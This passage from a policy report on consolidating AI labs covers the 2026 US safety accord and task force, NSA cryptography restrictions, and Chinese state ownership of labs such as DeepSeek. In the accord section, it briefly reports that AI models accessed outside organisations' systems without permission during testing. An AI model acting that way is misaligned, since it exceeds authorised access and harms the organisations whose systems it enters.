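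But a rescue can lead to a merger. The administration made Chrysler's aid conditional on an alliance with Fiat, which eventually bought the whole company. A year earlier, the Federal Reserve had lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy a failing rival, the investment bank Bear Stearns. Officials in a hurry may well prefer a private buyer that can take over at once. If OpenAI failed and Microsoft bought it with federal help, Epoch AI's list would still have five American frontier developers, but it would have four if Google were the buyer.

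### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September the administration was more concerned with the labs' safety than with government shares in them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The list includes all five American developers in Epoch AI's count, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

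The accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, not "super intelligence" in the usual sense. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) explains that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence".

The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the resulting reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

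Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord leaves each company with its own controls, auditors and board, so it does not put the labs under one command. If anything, it strengthens the separate boards. The labs meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which may expose them to some legal risk. The Defense Production Act protects competitors that cooperate under its procedure for voluntary agreements, but there is no sign that the administration used that procedure for the accord. Meetings about how to test a model are probably safe, but an agreement to delay new models would be much riskier because a customer could call it a conspiracy to limit supply.

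This mattered in September because Amodei had just called for a coordinated slowdown to give companies more time to evaluate new models, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. The three competitors were asking to coordinate the speed of AI development, and the government refused.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, refused. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

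Trump had said at the signing of the accord that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force has the wider purpose of coordinating federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

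Clayton has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Emil Michael, who took part in the contract talks with Anthropic, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

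The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force's conclusions should therefore arrive around 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

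The four leaders took a sterner tone with the companies than Trump had. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that late notification and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for labs to report hacks, security breaches and similar problems to the government early. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

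So far the task force has coordinated officials without merging the labs. Under its charter, it must prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", which would be hard to reconcile with a merger. But an administration that wanted to merge the labs would need the antitrust agencies to stand aside, the Pentagon to offer contracts and the Treasury to find money. The people who could arrange most of this now sit on one committee, whose chairman told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". They could plan a merger more easily than they could have a year earlier, though nothing suggests that they are doing so.

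### Cryptography research and the National Security Agency

The labs' closest reported coordination with the state in 2026 was on a much narrower subject, cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency.

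OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. In 1981 a study group that included academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers send the agency their papers on cryptography before publishing them, and some did. Those researchers kept working at their own universities, much as OpenAI and Anthropic remain separate companies.

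The small team might have been a bigger step, depending on what the NSA meant. A single team with researchers from both labs would have been a tiny merger, with one group and one supervisor for one line of research. If the NSA meant a team inside each company, the request was closer to an ordinary security rule. Either way, two fierce competitors agreed within days, at least in public, on how to handle a dangerous discovery. This supports the view that rivals can cooperate on specific risks without a common owner, although it probably helped that there were only two and that neither wanted to be blamed for breaking the codes that protect banking and private messages.

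The arrangement does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, which did not join the statement and whose models might find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Merging the five American developers would reduce the number of companies that had to agree, but it would not stop a Chinese lab from making the same discovery.

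## China's practice of backing several AI companies at once

From 2017 to mid-2025, the Chinese state gave AI companies a great deal of help, but it spread that help widely and did not merge the companies. The case for merging American labs nonetheless often assumes a unified Chinese competitor. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, thinks market competition has driven China's progress in AI as much as state planning has, though Washington has largely credited the planning.

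### The national team of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from then until early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time of ambitious goals, plenty of money and very little regulation.

The science ministry named the first four members of what became known as the national AI team at a meeting on 15 November 2017, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. It assigned each company its own field: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Baidu and iFlytek confirmed their selection to the South China Morning Post at the time. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018.

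Ten more companies joined in August 2019. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) lists them as Huawei, Hikvision, JD.com, Megvii, Mininglamp, Ping An, Qihoo 360, TAL Education, Xiaomi and Yitu. Their fields included basic software and hardware (Huawei), home automation (Xiaomi) and marketing (Mininglamp).

Being named to China's national AI team mainly gave companies access to public resources. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes places for Baidu to test its cars, city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the courts for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. In return, each company had to report to the ministry every year and build an "open innovation platform" where smaller firms could use its data and software.

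The title did not give a company a monopoly in its field. Companies applied for it and proposed their own fields, which overlapped, and many members competed in areas that the ministry had assigned to another company. The industry ministry's separate scheme was even less exclusive. According to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*, it planned in 2018 to choose up to three companies in each of 17 priority areas, which would allow up to 51 winners.

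The state also owned little of the team. Cheng and Lim calculate that it held an average of 6.17% of the 15 companies in December 2024. Ten of them had no state shareholding at all, and the surveillance company Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounts for almost half of the total. (Cheng and Lim's text mentions state equity in only three companies, but their table shows it in five, and the average is correct only with all five.)

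### Why provinces and cities back their own companies

The central government sets the goals, but local governments do much of the spending. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* explains how this produces so many companies. When Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities redirect their investment funds towards it. Private investors follow because they consider the sector a safe investment, and founders start companies where there is funding. The companies end up with very similar products, prices collapse, and most of the companies fail.

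By the end of 2024, China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion. Nearly a quarter of what such funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. National funds usually put money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds, many of them run by private investors. The national funds rarely choose the companies themselves.

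Local officials have reasons not to unite behind one national winner. They change posts every three to five years and want visible results before their next review, so they often require a company to reinvest in the area. A successful lab in Hangzhou does little for the career of an official in Hefei. Lin notes that the AI plan of Anhui, Hefei's province, justifies its investments by citing regional competition, not national security. A merger of the country's labs would presumably disappoint officials in every province except the one that got the headquarters.

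Cities and provinces also compete by making computing power cheap. Many issue vouchers that pay part of a start-up's bill at a data centre. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts their typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang province offered up to about $1.1 million. The USCC reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Other vouchers help ordinary businesses pay for AI models, which gives the developers more customers.

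Some local governments offer cash rewards for AI models. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for registering a model with the national regulator from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*. Hangzhou offered 50 million yuan for large foundation models.

Governments in China also buy AI for courts, hospitals and city services. Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how companies may use government data, and that companies often train on public, synthetic or their own data instead. This contradicts the common assumption that selling to governments gives Chinese companies unlimited government data.

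These subsidies explain why China has so many AI companies better than they explain the success of the best ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that a voucher can pay for a small specialised model but not for a frontier one. Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 regulatory filings shows that private companies consistently built most of the models, while state-owned companies and public laboratories mostly worked on infrastructure and narrow applications. Over 80% of the filings came from five provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which already had the most talent and money.

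China had earlier backed several companies at once in steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Wang counts about 500 electric car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 of which closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors became very good at making cheap cars, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla.

### The models of 2023 and the companies that stopped

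The national team did not produce the most important breakthrough, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese commentators then asked why nothing similar had come from China five years after the government's AI plan.

Companies then rushed to enter the market, and by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total by Wang's figures. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups were competing in what the Chinese press was calling the "Hundred Model War". The number of generative AI services registered with the internet regulator rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. It reached 439 by 30 June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules,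 says Internet regulator*.

These counts are a poor measure of how many serious developers China has. Companies can register models they adapted from someone else's, and local rewards encourage them to do so. But the register lists all of DeepSeek's models as a single entry, so it misses most of the progress at the best labs. Counts of open models vary just as widely. The USCC cites Epoch AI data showing 337 Chinese open models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022, while the Chinese government claimed 1,509.

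Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the Hundred Model War a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. He had a commercial interest in having fewer competitors, but his complaint is serious because China is so short of compute. In the USCC's comparison of the largest known training runs of 2025, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. Combining Chinese companies' chips could have narrowed that gap, so the compute shortage is probably the best argument for a Chinese merger.

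In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days. These companies could subsidize cheap AI with money from their other businesses, but start-ups could not keep prices that low for long.

Two of the "Six AI Tigers", the country's six best-known AI start-ups, soon scaled back. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that 01.AI stopped training foundation models in mid-2024 and turned to products for particular industries. Baichuan began cutting back at the end of that year to focus on healthcare. Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.ai) carried on at great expense. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, more than 12 times its revenue of 191 million yuan.

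Wang also cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years. Lin counts only 5,100 AI firms in China, so Wang's figure must use a much looser definition. Most of the 80,000 probably never trained an important model, which makes the closures less of a collapse than they sound.

The start-ups were also less independent of the big companies than they looked. By March 2024 Alibaba had invested in all of the six except StepFun, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Alibaba was competing with companies it partly owned, much as Google does with Anthropic.

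### DeepSeek and the difficulty of choosing early

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI success, was never on the national team. Lin writes that the company, which grew out of a hedge fund, at first avoided all outside investment and state funding to protect its international ambitions. (A state-backed fund has since negotiated to invest in it.)

The rest of the list was also a poor forecast of who would build the strongest general models. Of the four leading Chinese developers counted at the start (Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek), only Alibaba was among the 15. The ministry chose it for smart cities, and the Qwen language models that made it important came later. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023.

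The ministry could hardly have known this in 2017, when it chose respectable companies for fields that seemed promising. The most valuable field turned out not to be on its list. If the ministry had merged the team's AI staff into one company and reserved the country's best chips for it, DeepSeek would probably have had trouble getting started. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began in October 2022.

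DeepSeek's success alone does not show that spreading support is always better. The state also played a part in it, since the company hired from publicly funded universities and worked in a province keen on technology. A government choosing a champion in 2026 would also know far more than the ministry did, because it could already see which labs were leading. But the main technical approach could change again, and a merged lab would be committed to the one its managers understood best.

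### Managed pluralism and shared models

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) explains the system with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage consists of power stations, data centres, domestic chips and trained people, which central and local governments plan together. Yu calls this "managed pluralism", meaning that many companies compete on a stage the state owns and governs.

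Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang give a similar account on interest.co.nz, comparing the Chinese state to a platform company such as Apple, which sets the rules for the firms that sell through it. Apple can remove an app from its store, but it does not write the apps or merge their developers.

How many companies China backs depends on the product. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds strong financial support for a few large chip companies and open competition in software. Chip factories cost so much and take so long to build that backing dozens of them would be ruinous. If training frontier models came to cost as much as building chip factories, Beijing might also concentrate its support on a few labs.

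The USCC's *Two Loops* helps explain why many separate labs have not simply duplicated each other's work. Most of them publish their model weights, so the others can soon use a good idea from one lab. ByteDance built a popular video-captioning model on Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek based a smaller version of its R1 reasoning model on Qwen. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that after Moonshot released a model in 2025 that was excellent at coding, Alibaba improved Qwen's coding skills within about a week.

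In the first of the paper's two loops, labs publish models, others improve them, and the improvements feed into the next round. The second loop is the flow of data from Chinese industry.

The first loop provides some of the expected benefits of a merger, since the labs effectively share part of their research. But they do not share chips, and some withhold their best work. For example, the strongest video models from ByteDance and Kuaishou remain closed, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026). The second loop also has gaps. The USCC notes that data security law limits how far the owners of large apps can share personal data with other developers, and a co-founder of Z.ai has complained that China's good data are scattered.

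The USCC leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it because its labs lacked chips. If the chip shortage was the main reason, labs might publish less once they had more computing power or a clear lead, and the case for merging them would become stronger.

### Whether Chinese companies are one actor

One objection is that this competition would not matter in a crisis, because the Communist Party has authority over every company. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that China's AI companies belong to a "new national system". The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into large-scale products. On this view, the state wants AGI for itself, whichever company develops it.

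The Party has many ways to influence a company it doesn't own. State bodies hold "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. These are often only about 1% of the stock but carry special rights, such as a veto over major decisions. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work. Developers must register public AI services before launch. In a later article, the Jamestown Foundation describes control of information as a core design requirement for Chinese AI.

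The state has sometimes used its power harshly. After Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in 2020, Beijing cancelled the $37 billion share sale of its affiliate Ant Group and later fined Alibaba about $2.75 billion. In April 2026 regulators ordered the reversal of Meta's completed purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

But companies also influence the state. Lin reports that regulators softened their proposed 2023 rules on generative AI under pressure from industry. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses *Governing Digital China* by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, who see companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state. That relationship is closer than regulation but leaves companies more freedom than direct command would.

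The large number of Chinese AI companies doesn't settle whether China is a single actor in AI, because it could be one even if its companies compete in quiet times. The Ant and Manus cases don't settle it either, because they show only that Beijing can stop a company from doing something. To run the companies as one project, Beijing would have to get competitors to cooperate on something that requires a large sacrifice from each of them.

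A good test would be how ByteDance responded if Beijing told it to hand a large share of its processors to DeepSeek. Prompt obedience would be strong evidence of a single actor, whereas months of bargaining or a token transfer would suggest several. A milder version of this test is already under way. Lin writes that Beijing has been blocking companies from buying American chips they could legally import, so that they buy Huawei's instead. It would be useful to know how many companies comply even when this delays their next model.

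It would also be hard to call the leading labs independent if they all stopped publishing their weights within days of a private instruction, or shared their best unpublished training methods with competitors. Price competition so far suggests that they are independent, since companies kept it up into 2026 despite official warnings. That evidence is fairly weak, however. Wang reports that many observers doubt the government really wants to end the price war, because cheap AI spreads faster through the economy.

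Lin suggests measuring each company's ties to the state by its dependence on government contracts, the official positions its key staff hold and whether it offers the state something no one else can. These measures would help Washington decide which companies to restrict, but they would not fully show whether the companies would act together. One lab might depend on Shanghai's government and another on Beijing's, and both could be close to the state while remaining bitter competitors.

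The existing evidence is probably enough for counting poles. No Chinese lab could defy Beijing for long, so counting states fits China better than counting companies. This does not mean that China already has the advantages of a merged project, such as pooled chips and a single research plan. Beijing has merged competitors in other industries, including the two train makers that became CRRC in 2015, but the state already owned both of them. To do the same with Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, it would have to take over companies whose founders and private investors still run them.

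## State ownership and pressure to consolidate in China since 2025

In the summer of 2025 Chinese leaders began to complain publicly that local governments were putting too much money into AI. Xi Jinping cautioned those governments in July. According to Fortune, Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning body, told reporters on 29 August that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition".

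Zhang was mainly talking about provinces. They were to build on their existing resources and industries and stop copying each other, so that AI would not repeat the overcapacity and falling prices of the electric car industry. Zhang did not say which part of AI had attracted too much investment, but data centres are a plausible guess, since so much of the money was going there.

At the same briefing, the NDRC promised more support for private companies so that more "dark horses" could emerge. The term probably referred to DeepSeek, which few officials had heard of two years earlier. An agency that wanted a single national lab would be unlikely to promise this support, so the warning looks like an attempt to cut duplicated local projects and is weak evidence of any plan to combine the leading labs.

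Since then, the state has bought shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) cites the data company PitchBook, which counted fewer than ten AI deals a year by government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. That many deals suggests the state was still spreading its money widely. It is harder to tell whether it has begun to favour a few of the best labs.

### State investors in Moonshot AI

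Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, raised about $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. The Next Web (2026) reports that the investment arm of Meituan, the food-delivery company, led the round with more than $200 million. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, also took part.

State funds appeared on Moonshot's shareholder list later that month. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, names the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, which belongs to the Shanghai government. It calls this one of the clearest signs yet that the "national team" is consolidating around a few AI champions. "National team" here means state investors, not the 15 companies that the science ministry picked from 2017 onward.

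More state money followed in July, when a vehicle of the national social security fund became a shareholder, according to the technology site Bianews. Moonshot then closed a $3.5 billion round at a valuation of $35 billion, Phoenix Technology reported, citing Bloomberg. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund was said to be among the lead investors, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*.

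The size of these state holdings is not public, but the valuations imply a rough upper limit. Investors in the May and July rounds received at most a tenth of the company per round, and some of them were private. The state's combined share is therefore probably well under 20%, and none of the reports mentions a state veto or board seat.

China Mobile may matter more as a supplier than as a shareholder. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that the company runs large data centres and could put Kimi into phone services with hundreds of millions of users. A steady supply of computing power is valuable to a lab short of chips, and a supplier can threaten to withdraw it. But Alibaba, another Moonshot shareholder, also has data centres, so Moonshot would have another possible supplier.

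### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the more telling case, because the state seemed about to become its most important outside investor and then did not.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money until 2026. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, report that Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan the company raised that June. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), the internet company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested 1 billion. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state fund behind the country's biggest chipmakers, did not lead the round, although several outlets had reported in May that it would.

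The national AI industry fund bought about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). This was a small investment for a fund created in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan.

DeepSeek's second funding round followed within months. In early October it stood at $12 billion or more with Tencent's backing, and Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, notes that reports differed on whether it would reach $15 billion. The round ultimately raised about 105.5 billion yuan, a little under $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, about $92 billion, and calls the deal the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI firm. Chip prices were one reason the round was so large. While DeepSeek was raising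 the money, the price in China of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries.

DeepSeek has not published the terms of either round. Much of what outsiders know comes from company registers and from filings by small listed investors, one of them a luggage maker whose stake works out at 0.0114%. The registered shareholders after the change of 17 November, as listed in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), are these:

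| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Whose money | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang's | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang's | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | Second-round investors | Liang, as its manager |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | First-round investors | Liang, as its manager |
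| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state's | The fund |

Outside investors put their money into two partnerships that own DeepSeek shares, and a management company 99% owned by Liang decides how to vote those shares. The investors get the economic benefit but no votes. In the first round they also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public earlier, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Only the national fund could buy its shares directly. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang's own economic share is still about 67%, and his share of the votes is larger.

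The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts state investors' share of DeepSeek's second funding round at 27%, up from 2% in the first, and their share of both rounds combined at about 19%, according to a Chinese summary by the technology site Zhidongxi.

The register supports the 27% figure. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each investor contributed to the second partnership. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each supplied 7.65%, an affiliate of China Life 4.78%, China Telecom 2.87%, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC 1.91% together, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60%. Together with the national fund's second direct investment, these contributions make up about 27% of the round.

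These percentages are shares of a funding round, not of the company. Investors in the second round bought about 17.4% of DeepSeek, so the state's 27% of that round is a little under 5% of the company. Adding what the national fund already held brings the state's total to roughly 5%, which is also the stake OpenAI offered Washington. This total counts only investors that are plainly state-owned or state-controlled, and some public money has probably also come in through private funds. By the same calculation, Tencent alone has about 4%.

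The state itself can vote only the national fund's 0.39% stake. A stake that small cannot block anything unless it comes with special rights, like the golden shares in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. No public account mentions such rights at DeepSeek, but the register would not necessarily show them.

The negotiations also suggest that the state was not using the funding round to take control of DeepSeek. DeepSeek screened its investors, told them little about the business and mostly refused to discuss terms. According to 杨, at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through the kind of partnership used for the round. If the state had been seeking control, DeepSeek would probably have changed that structure to let the investor in.

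After visiting WAIC, Shanghai's big AI conference, in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin described DeepSeek as partly state-owned. This was technically correct, but the state held only 0.28% at the time, far less than the phrase suggests. Graylin's other point, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), is more convincing. He thinks investors value DeepSeek so highly partly because they expect the state to back it. If the investors are right, DeepSeek is already a national champion of sorts, though the state has paid for little of it.

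A Republican-led investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in late 2026 that China's leading AI developers keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The committees describe the developers' free models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and write that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

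This is one side's case, made by politicians who want Congress to fund an American alternative. The part about state shareholders is accurate but incomplete. The companies named as supplying documents and briefings were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. All three are American users of Chinese models, so they likely know more about why the models sell than about who controls the labs. The committees also had classified briefings. The ownership figures suggest that the founder answers to Beijing as a citizen and as the head of a regulated business, but hardly at all through state shareholding.

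### Why companies do not always want state money

Graylin reports that central and local governments in China are seeking shares in start-ups, and that companies with plans abroad often resist. Foreign customers and regulators may avoid dealing with a company that has a state shareholder. Graylin also finds that Chinese labs earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on foreign users, which makes this reluctance a bigger problem than it once was.

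Z.ai, by contrast, took state investment early. In March 2025 alone, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested roughly 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan, respectively. But the United States had already put Z.ai on an export blacklist that January, so the company had less of a foreign reputation to protect. Investments from three cities in one month also look more like the old competition between local governments than a central plan.

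Companies can now raise money without the state. Z.ai was worth about $95 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange in June 2026, and it planned to spend the proceeds of a mainland listing on its own pursuit of AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department. These plans suggest that neither company expects to be merged soon.

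### The Manus order and limits on travel

Beijing has used much more force to keep AI companies Chinese than it has to combine them.

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its founders started in China, moved the company to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell it to Meta for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government opened a review in January 2026, although the deal was formally between an American company and a Singaporean one. In March the Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. On 27 April China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

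By October Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. Peng reports that it was reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. Graylin had heard in July that Tencent was about to buy Manus for more than Meta had offered. A sale to Tencent would have suited a government that wanted fewer, larger companies, but the October reports describe new funding for a separate business.

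The order therefore left China with one more independent AI company than it would otherwise have had. It did not change the number of frontier labs, because Manus built its product mostly on other developers' models. Its wider effect is probably on founders, who now know that moving to Singapore may not put a company beyond the NDRC's reach.

Limits on travel have a similar purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Nobody has published a general rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover. They keep researchers in China but do not assign them to one lab. A researcher can still move from DeepSeek to ByteDance, for example, so Chinese labs still have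 to compete for talent.

Restrictions on the models themselves could change the industry's structure more. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering tighter export controls on the most advanced Chinese models. Lab leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their weights. He suggests that the labs had not yet been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded.

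If imposed, the controls would also reduce model sharing between Chinese labs, which now gives them some of the benefits of a merger. A lab cannot restrict published weights to Chinese users, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on.

### Hygon and Sugon

The clearest recent attempt at a large merger in Chinese computing was in hardware, and it failed.

Hygon, which designs processors and AI chips, and Sugon, which builds servers and supercomputers, announced on 25 May 2025 that Hygon would absorb Sugon. Sugon grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which still backs its largest shareholder. Securities regulators had loosened the rules on such mergers days earlier, and officials had been encouraging listed technology companies to combine. In June the companies set the terms at 0.5525 new Hygon shares for each Sugon share, which valued Sugon at about 116 billion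 yuan ($16 billion).

On 9 December they called off the deal, explaining that it was large, involved many parties and had taken a long time to work out, and that market conditions had changed considerably since they planned it. Share prices of Chinese chip companies had soared, so an exchange ratio fixed in June no longer matched what investors thought each company was worth.

The merger of Sugon and Hygon was about as easy as a merger of that size gets, because Sugon already owned nearly 28% of Hygon and the two companies worked closely together and sold different products. But the deal still needed two-thirds of the votes at each company's shareholder meeting and a way to buy out shareholders who objected, despite the state's influence over Sugon.

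Merging frontier labs would be much harder. Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Moonshot is preparing one in Hong Kong. Each new listing adds thousands of owners who would want a good price. The labs also compete directly with each other, and their founders would have to agree on who would run the merged company.

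A single failed deal is weak evidence, and there is no sign that Beijing badly wanted this one. A government that can undo a purchase by Meta could presumably have put more pressure on two domestic companies. The merger also wouldn't have concentrated the industry much, because Huawei, Cambricon and several smaller designers would have kept making competing AI chips.

### Fewer exhibitors and more serious entrants

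Reports conflict on whether the number of Chinese developers is falling or growing. Graylin writes that the 2025 Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on display, that the number had fallen sharply a year later, and that consolidation was "well advanced". In October 2026, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that had started developing large models. It compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. They are apparently the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan.

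Both accounts can be right. The companies that dropped out were mostly small, and many had only adapted other people's models. The new entrants have profitable businesses and many users, so they can afford to lose money on AI for years. Smaller ventures are also still appearing. Peng mentions a former core engineer on Tencent's models who was raising money for a new company in October.

None of the departures in these reports resulted from an official merging one lab with another. They are what one would expect from a price war in an expensive industry, and 01.AI and Baichuan had already stopped pursuing frontier models before the NDRC mentioned disorderly competition. A government trying to close the field would also be unlikely to let companies from other industries join while chips were so scarce.

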